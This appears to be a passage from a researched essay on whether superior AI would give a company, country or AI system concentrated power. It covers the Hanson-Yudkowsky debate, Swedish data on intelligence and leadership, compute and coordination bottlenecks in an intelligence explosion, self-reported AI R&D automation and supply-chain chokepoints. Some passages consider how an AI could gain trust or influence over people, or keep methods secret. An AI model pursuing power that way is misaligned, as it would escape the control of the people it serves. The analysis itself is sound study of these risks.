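The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single ability that works on everything. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky on this question. In a 2011 post, *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson compares hopes of a breakthrough in general intelligence to hopes of a grand theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once. He sees intelligence as an average over many mental tasks. People get better at these tasks through many separate improvements, so he thinks a single project is unlikely to get far ahead on all of them.

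Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's broader position, though he says Hanson hasn't confirmed the summary. On this view, no AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, because the rest of the world economy would be working on the same problems. AI would speed up growth gradually, and the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

Hanson often responds to a claimed advantage for AI by asking why humans don't have it already. Humanity can't spend all its effort on AI research because most people have to earn a living, and an AI would presumably have to pay for its computers too. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could do simple paid work with a small part of its computing, whereas a human clerk needs a whole brain. If many AIs competed for such work, pay would fall, so his answer depends on one AI already being well ahead.

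Large language models have proved more general than Hanson's picture suggests, since a single model can write code, translate and draft contracts. But these models learn from text on all those subjects, and several companies offer models of roughly similar ability, which fits his view that no project is likely to get far ahead.

### What Swedish test scores show

Sweden has unusually good data on whether intelligent people become powerful. Until recently nearly every Swedish man took military tests at about 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

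The military recorded each man's height and measured his cognitive ability with tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists interviewed him to assess his "noncognitive" ability, which included persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. To combine the three traits, the economists weighted each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Noncognitive ability got a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent.

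| Share of men who scored lower than the median chief executive | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 66% | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 73% | 92% |
| Height | 57% | 74% |
| All three combined | 77% | 95% |

Small companies here have less than 100 million Swedish kronor in assets (about $13 million), and large ones have more than 10 billion. Only 148 of the men ran a large company. None of the 148 came from the bottom three of the nine cognitive ability bands, though those three contain a fifth of all the men. About 17 per cent of the 148 came from the top band, which contains 4 per cent of all the men.

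Chief executives of large companies had lower cognitive scores on average than doctors, and about the same scores as engineers. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive, and about 18,000 of those whose occupation is known were in corporate management. Adams and colleagues conclude that a favourable mix of traits may be necessary for reaching the top but isn't sufficient. The three traits explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive.

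When the economists looked at one trait at a time, a standard deviation of cognitive ability added 0.55 percentage points to a man's chance of being a chief executive, which averaged 1.1 per cent. A standard deviation of height added 0.24 points. Patel's remark that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height therefore doesn't hold for company heads, although few of them have the kind of power Patel was writing about.

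Research on Swedish politicians is closer to his subject. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. An earlier draft, covering only municipal politicians, found that they were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. The larger study found that politicians were an able group even compared with others from the same family, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the result. Politicians also came from all social backgrounds in roughly even proportions.

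In both careers, intelligence helps, but most intelligent people don't reach the top. Both studies cover a rich democracy with orderly ways of choosing leaders, and the one on chief executives leaves out women. A more serious limitation for the AI debate is that human intelligence varies over a narrow range. The median large-company chief executive was only about one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability, and nobody in either study could copy himself or think a thousand times faster than his rivals. Similarly, if all adults were between 175 and 180 centimetres tall, height would explain little about who plays professional basketball, but a player three metres tall would still have an enormous advantage.

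Comparisons between species cover a wider range of intelligence. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that it may not always translate directly into power, and that it can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason for those limits to be near the human level. They note that human intelligence, despite its many limitations, put people on the Moon, while chimpanzees are nowhere near doing so.

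In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools. People's ability to change their environment has grown enormously since prehistory, while human biology has changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that makes people more capable. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments have begun to test the prediction about persuasion.

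Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the human brain wasn't sufficient, since people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without much power over nature. But chimpanzees could never have built up the knowledge that humans did. An AI also wouldn't have to start from scratch as early humans did, because developers train it on much of what people have written. The argument about tools is also less reassuring if the leader keeps the best tool for itself.

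### Copies and automated firms

The evidence on people may also mislead because it concerns individuals. Patel himself thinks intelligence matters much more for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. The national figures are poor evidence because many were compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn, whom critics fault for using small and unrepresentative samples. Wealth also pays for better schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores. Even without these figures, it is clear that a semiconductor industry takes thousands of skilled people working together.

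An AI can be a group of this kind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from five strong players. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that the team played far above the level of its best members, but lost because people can't copy skills from one mind to another. A team of AIs could give every member the skill of the best one. Yudkowsky later added that the game is substantially weaker evidence because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. His broader comparison doesn't depend on the game. People need years of schooling, sleep at night and have to explain their ideas in words, while a trained AI can be copied in full.

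Copies of an AI tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could all make the same mistake. Human groups largely avoid this weakness. But the copies' owner can do without much of the human cooperation that Patel considers the main source of power.

A reader who replied to Patel argues that, with the right training data, an AI could have both a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could pursue the same goals. Yudkowsky's remark that charisma comes from the brain supports the claim that an AI could have this social skill. But trust is harder to get than charm. People also trust others because of their record, because they share interests or because they can hold them to account, so charm alone wouldn't get a stranger command of an army. An AI might earn that kind of trust over several years, or do without it by advising someone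 who already has it.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete other firms "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outwit everyone else. Power could still become highly concentrated. If a few automated firms took most of the market, their owners could gain a large share of economic power and use the money to seek political influence, without any AI seeking power for itself. If the market were split among many such firms with different owners, power might shift from workers to owners without any one owner gaining control. The outcome depends partly on who can run the most copies of an AI, since every copy needs chips and electricity.

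## What holds back AI capability today

A company with the best AI gains power from it in several steps. It has to turn research into better models, its customers have to get useful work out of them, and some of that work has to change things in the physical world. All of this takes chips and electricity. Something other than intelligence can run short at any step, and researchers have started to measure these shortages. Most of their studies measure absolute limits and don't compare the leader with its rivals.

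### Chips or researchers

A developer could extend its lead fastest by using the chips it already owns to run AI researchers. If AI became as good as human researchers, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of them, and they would find still better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to keep accelerating without new hardware, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

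Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the firms reacted as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing leads firms to use 2 per cent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2.

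Their basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could easily make up for a lack of chips. An explosion would then be possible, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The other version, which counts experiments on models close to the largest size instead of calculations, gives an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

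The results differ because calculations got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at the largest size costs ten times as much. Over the decade, firms spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the relevant price is that of a calculation, this suggests that firms were using computing in place of people, but if it is that of an experiment, it suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

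Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The basic one uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. Instead, the result changed completely. The version with experiments has a worse problem because it assumes that firms always use a third as much computing for research as for training. Firms rarely publish how much they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu apply a ratio that a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a firm can run then never changes, although it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to compare. They accept that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

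*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It estimates that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two figures may not count the same things. Using a different ratio would not change either elasticity if the ratio stayed constant over the decade, but could change both if it varied. Whitfill and Wu also worked on the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

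The basic estimate of the elasticity, 2.58, also depends on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, and calculating the price of computing another way gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. In their own model, however, any elasticity below 1 means that chips hold back an explosion, unless ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

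*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, is more optimistic about getting around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers might be able to keep speeding them up. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a firm can run at the largest scale, because the largest models benefit from the same improvements. Both points can be true, because better algorithms let a developer run more experiments every year only if it can learn what it needs from models as capable as last year's best, rather than having to test ideas on its newest and largest model.

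Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' skill at making such predictions stays the same. An AI that predicted much better than people do would need fewer large experiments, so intelligence could partly make up for a shortage of chips. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing mixed, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training.

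### How many researchers can work at once

Even a developer with plenty of chips couldn't speed up research without limit. A factory owner who doubles the number of workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by having the new ones repeat what the old ones do. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same paper, and the second copy adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models overlook how hard it is to divide research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

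He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. Adding engineers, however many, won't double productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, and it usually takes several rounds before the factory runs better. An accurate simulation of the production line would let the engineers test many ideas at once, but they would have to build it first.

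AI research has similar delays. Some of the calculations in a training run have to be done in sequence, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, up to a limit that only further technology can raise.

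If the ceiling rises as quickly as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology, it delays an explosion of technology. If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automating research may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable. His argument is theoretical, and he says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when adding agents stops helping.

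Unlike many shortages, a shortage of good ways to coordinate AI researchers would hurt the leader more than its rivals. If 100,000 AI researchers make little more progress in a month than 10,000, a rival with a tenth of the chips, and so a tenth of the AI researchers, can almost keep up. The leader's best response would be to develop better coordination methods and keep those methods secret.

### Whether progress sustains itself yet

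Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now speed up by itself, without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress sustains itself if a more capable model raises research productivity enough, and that research improves the next model enough.

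They break this into three quantities, which have to multiply to more than 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra research per point} \times \text{points from better algorithms} > 1$$

They take the return to research as 1, because each year algorithms have become about three times as efficient while the people and chips used to improve them have also tripled. An algorithm is three times as efficient if it needs a third of the computing to train an equally capable model. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, because making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. So one extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

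Nobody has measured this directly. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume the benefit was close to zero in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from that month, so they spread the fourfold gain over those 16 points and get about 9 per cent a point. This is below the threshold of 15 per cent, which the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only about 4 per cent a point.

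The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress doesn't sustain itself at present, but they think the return is rising and don't rule out that it could soon be high enough, and the available numbers don't support a much firmer conclusion.

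Progress that sustains itself for a while may also stop. If software already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double the software's efficiency. Some improvements are only useful in very large models, so AI researchers might find excellent algorithms and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. AI may also get much better at tasks where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, without getting much better at messier work. A developer could then be far ahead at improving algorithms and only a little ahead at negotiating or running a factory.

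Outsiders depend on AI companies for evidence about how much AI speeds up the companies' research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show this. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its research and development, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. According to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

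These figures are self-reported, and they measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

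METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, criticises this kind of reasoning. METR points out that people struggle to report accurately in surveys how much AI speeds them up. It also objects that Anthropic's argument misses the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

Human review already slows down work at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes so much code that checking it has become the constraint. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that if one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts determine how long the whole takes.

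### From writing code to software people use

Software developers outside the AI companies have the same problem, and there is much better evidence about them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, so the comparison group was less likely to include undetected AI users.

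The developers used tools that suggest the next piece of code as the developer types, tools that write code alongside the developer, and tools that carry out a whole task alone. The table shows how much more they produced after adopting all three kinds.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
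| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, as one would expect if the scarce resource comes late in the process. For example, if a programmer with AI writes three times as many changes but the colleague who checks them can still handle only ten a day, unchecked changes pile up and users get new versions about as often as before. If AI were not much use, commits would have risen little too, and if nothing later in the process were scarce, releases would have risen about as much as commits.

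Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, even lower than the values Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They base this estimate on how the gains shrink from stage to stage, so it could partly reflect something other than a shortage of reviewers. For example, AI may write longer code than necessary, which would add lines without giving developers more to release.

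More software doesn't mean more users, either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. It's unclear from the data whether these apps are worse than earlier ones or people need time to discover them. Either way, a company that can produce apps almost for free still has to compete for people's attention.

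The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and it can measure quality only indirectly. Companies also use AI most for programming, and the effects across the wider economy seem smaller so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

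Some of these limits are partly a choice. A bank has good reason to have people check the code that moves its customers' money. Someone who cares less about mistakes can move faster by skipping the checks or leaving them to another AI. So a shortage of human reviewers holds back careful organisations more than reckless ones, and it may not hold back a careless leader at all.

### Work in a laboratory

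Someone or something still has to carry out an AI's advice, even when the advice is good. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much that matters with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biological tasks to carry out by themselves over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

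Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

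AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so the trial suggests that such tests are a poor guide to what an inexperienced person can do in a laboratory. The trial is much weaker evidence about AI today, since newer models appear to be untested in a trial of this kind. It is also weak evidence about large organisations, which can employ people who already have the practical skills. The number of trained staff limits how much these organisations can do at once, but they can raise that limit over a few years by spending money.

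### Chips, memory and electricity

Research, programming and advice all use the same chips, so a developer that devotes more of them to experiments has fewer left to serve its customers. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. But the computing used to train leading models has grown even faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. If both trends continued, each new training run would take up a larger share of the world's chips than the last. That can't continue forever, so growth in training will eventually have to slow unless chip production speeds up.

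More processors don't help without enough memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data as fast as the processor uses it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, so a developer with plenty of money and a contract for processors may still have to wait for one of these companies to expand its factories.

The difficulty with electricity is getting a very large amount of it to one site. There is no general shortage, since the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. But a company can often build a data centre faster than the local utility can build the power lines and substations to supply it. Some companies install their own gas turbines instead, but they have to wait for those too.

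Local people can also block data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over the past three years. This is a shortage of consent more than of anything physical, and better AI doesn't obviously help with it. A company can try to buy consent by offering a town lower electricity bills or more tax revenue, but the town can still refuse.

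Money may also run short. Developers pay for most of their chips with investors' money, and their budgets can't keep multiplying unless revenue eventually grows too. Cunningham and colleagues mention that developers could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments in AI.

Most of these shortages affect some developers more than others. A leading developer that signed contracts for chips and power several years ago can keep expanding while a newcomer waits for a grid connection. This advantage may outweigh the disadvantage of needing more power from the local grid.

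### Robots and factories

AI might eventually remove some of these physical limits by building what it lacks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how this could happen. At first, AI would direct human workers, which the report suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could double in about a year. Much later, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

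With a doubling time of one year, the number of robots would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The one-year estimate assumes that AI already does all the thinking, so engineers and managers are no longer scarce. It also requires robots that can do every physical job in their own supply chain, from mining copper to making motors and chips, because any job left to people would hold back the rest. Trammell's robot factory also suggests that somebody has to design, build and test each generation of factories before the next one can improve on it, and having more robots doesn't necessarily shorten that wait.

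The robots would also need land, ore and permission to build. A town that can block a data centre can presumably block a robot factory too, so growth might be fastest where a government can overrule local objections or where the owner already controls a large, empty territory.

If one country starts a year before another and both double their robots every year, the first always has twice as many. That ratio rises only if the first country grows faster, for instance because it learns more from building more factories, or if it uses its lead to keep the other from growing.

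## Where returns come from in economic competition

A leading company can grow faster than its rivals because its size lowers its costs, because it stays well organised at a size where others don't, or because it owns something everyone else has to buy. Wealth can also concentrate without any company beating another, if machines take over people's work and income moves from workers to owners.

### Large fixed costs and cheap copies

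Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, but letting one more person use it costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, treat this as a classic case of economies of scale, in which the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year training a new model and $20 a year serving each customer. With 100 million customers, it spends a total of $30 per customer. A rival with the same training and serving costs but only 10 million customers spends $120 per customer. If both charge $50 a year, the larger developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year and the smaller one loses $700 million. The larger one can then spend its profit on a better model.

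A developer can also spread the cost of training over several industries, because the same model can check computer code, edit text and plan holidays.

The number of developers that a market can support depends on how much customers pay beyond the cost of serving them, and on how much each developer must spend to keep up. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer needs $10 billion a year to stay among the leaders, the market can support at most six. If the surplus rises to $300 billion and the cost of keeping up to $100 billion, it can support only three. An industry with room for only one company is a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years, which pushes the industry toward natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and they don't claim to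 know which will grow faster.

Low costs bring a developer little profit if customers see no difference between its model and its competitors' models. In November 2024, users who compared OpenAI's best model with Google's could be expected to prefer OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time. When products are this similar, companies can win customers by undercutting each other, until prices barely cover the cost of running the models and nobody earns back what they spent on training. Many observers thought prices had already fallen that far, according to Korinek and Vipra.

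A leader therefore needs some reason for customers to stay. On a social network, people stay because their friends are there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, and habit matters more. Developers can also use customers' conversations to improve their models, though this isn't the main way models get better. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can even favour a company that is behind. If a model learns most of what it can from the first thousand conversations about tax returns, the leader gains little from the next million, while a follower has yet to collect the most useful ones.

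Good models also help build the next ones. Korinek and Vipra think this may let the leading developer keep pulling further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this condition holds.

A company can also improve its relative position by hindering its competitors. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. OpenAI was also vulnerable to such pressure, because Microsoft was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing and had begun to develop competing models. Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI, which at the time had far more paying users than any other developer.

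### Why companies stop growing

Large organisations are hard to run. If size had no such drawbacks, economies of scale might eventually leave a single company running most of the economy. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Companies cut down on conversations by creating departments and reporting lines, but managers then depend on what their subordinates tell them. A factory manager who could produce 1,200 machines a month may claim that the limit is 1,000, so that head office sets an easy target. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work has better information than the person who wants it done, and different aims.

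In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI could remove much of this cost. If a company's workers are all copies of one AI that serves the same person, they have no reason to lie to each other. Head office could ask how many machines the factory can make and trust the answer. The company could then keep growing well past the size at which a human organisation becomes inefficient.

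Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence*, and added that an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. People who change jobs take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and Korinek and Vipra note that new developers often have to recruit from leading companies. A company staffed by AI could keep its methods secret for longer, making it harder for rivals to catch up.

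Dai also expects monopolies in different industries to gain from merging. Suppose one company makes all the steel and another makes all the cars. The steel for a car costs $20 to make, there are no other costs, and the number of cars sold is 100 minus the price in dollars. The steelmaker earns most by charging $60, and the carmaker then earns most by charging $80. They sell 20 cars and make a joint profit of $1,200. If they merge and pass on the steel at cost, the most profitable price for a car is $60, and they sell 40 cars and make $1,600. Customers also pay less, so a regulator might welcome the merger. In companies run by people, the cost of managing a larger company can cancel this gain, but Dai thinks that AI workers would let the merged company keep most of it.

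Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with parts of this in the comments. He said that in the large companies where he had worked, his aims matched the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand and would have been expensive to explain to everyone. Workers with identical aims would still have this problem. Dai replied that a company could let its divisions operate almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination is worth the trouble. Shah saw a smaller drawback in this, because divisions of one company don't compete, and it is hard to tell how well a division is doing if it is the only producer of what it makes.

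By the end, Shah had become more convinced that conflicting aims harm companies much more than poor communication does. Dai remained a little unsure, because Robin Hanson had written that people with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. Trammell's work on parallel research gives another reason for doubt, since copies of an AI that agree about everything still have to wait for one another's results.

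Shah and Dai also disagreed about the law. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from becoming too powerful. Dai pointed out that American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a steel monopoly and a car monopoly don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply anyway, though both admitted they weren't experts. Regulators do sometimes oppose mergers between companies at different stages of production. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up two months later. But a company that grows by adding AI workers doesn't need merger approval.

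Shah worried more about governments, because a government that used AI to centralise the economy might escape its voters' control. Dai thought countries that resisted centralisation would fall behind those that didn't. Shah asked what, apart from war, would make a less efficient country disappear. Dai accepted that it might survive, but with a shrinking share of the world's resources and less bargaining power. Its citizens could still grow richer while this happened.

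Dai's argument applies even if all companies have equally good AI. If every company can hire the same AI workers, every company can grow larger, and the economy has room for fewer companies. Equal access to AI might therefore prevent a single developer from dominating but still leave most industries with fewer owners. The argument is untested, since no large company yet runs on AI workers alone.

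### Who gains from a shortage

The formula for two resources shows how a shortage limits output, but not who gets the income. Suppose a developer can use a chip for an hour to provide a service that customers value at $10, and providing that hour costs the chip's owner $2. That leaves a gain of $8 to be divided. If several equally good developers want more chips than are available, they bid the hourly price up to nearly $10, and the chip owners get nearly all of the $8.

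Now suppose chip factories catch up with demand, but there isn't enough electricity to run all the chips. Owners of idle chips bid against each other for electricity, and the $8 goes to whoever controls the supply. Economists call this income a rent because it is more than the owner would need to be paid to keep supplying the resource.

The same amount of money changes hands in both cases, but it goes to different people. A bottleneck therefore prevents concentration only if many people own the scarce resource. If a thousand small power companies share the $8, nobody becomes especially powerful, but if one company owns all the power stations, power is concentrated in that company instead of in AI developers.

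A leading developer can also gain from the shortage. Suppose its model is better, so an hour of chip time produces a service worth $15. It can offer slightly more than $10 for the hour, which no rival can afford to match, and still keep almost $5. If it can use every available chip on these terms, its rivals get none. If chips were plentiful, those rivals could stay in business by selling a slightly worse service at a lower price. Chip suppliers may prefer to sell some of their chips to weaker developers, even for less money, because they would lose their bargaining power if only one customer remained.

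High income is therefore not a sure sign that a company has become more productive. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that revenue per employee at AI companies reflects their power to set prices and their control over knowledge and infrastructure more than any clear increase in output.

### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated each stage of AI production is, from raw materials to finished models. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier gives 100², or 10,000, and four equal ones give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

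| Stage | Suppliers counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Companies | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | 10,000 | 1 |
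| Cobalt refining | Countries | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1 |

Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. China leads in all four minerals in the table and produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips.

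Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises as one moves upstream from the models towards the raw materials, while most of the public debate is about the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the index counts companies at some stages and countries at others. Where it counts countries, hundreds of Chinese companies could compete with each other and still count as one supplier. When Akimitsu counts AI models by their developers' country, they score 5,539, almost as much as cobalt refining, though this figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. But the finding doesn't depend entirely on this mismatch, since the index still rises from 1,150 for models to 10,000 for lithography among the stages where it counts companies.

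The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models and makes it easy to switch between them. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or another developer's app directly, who are more likely to stay with one company out of habit.

A high score also doesn't show how much a supplier can demand, because the owner of a chokepoint may need its customers almost as much as they need it. ASML has no competitor, but only a handful of companies can use its most advanced machines, and it would lose much of its income if TSMC stopped buying them.

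For minerals, Akimitsu argues that a loss of supply is a greater danger than a high price. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price makes the chip less than 1 per cent more expensive, but without gallium the manufacturer can't make the chip. In principle, a supplier whose product nobody could replace might charge almost the whole value of the chip, but a price that high would bring in new suppliers. Gallium occurs in aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. China therefore has more power to cause a sudden shortage than to charge very high prices for decades.

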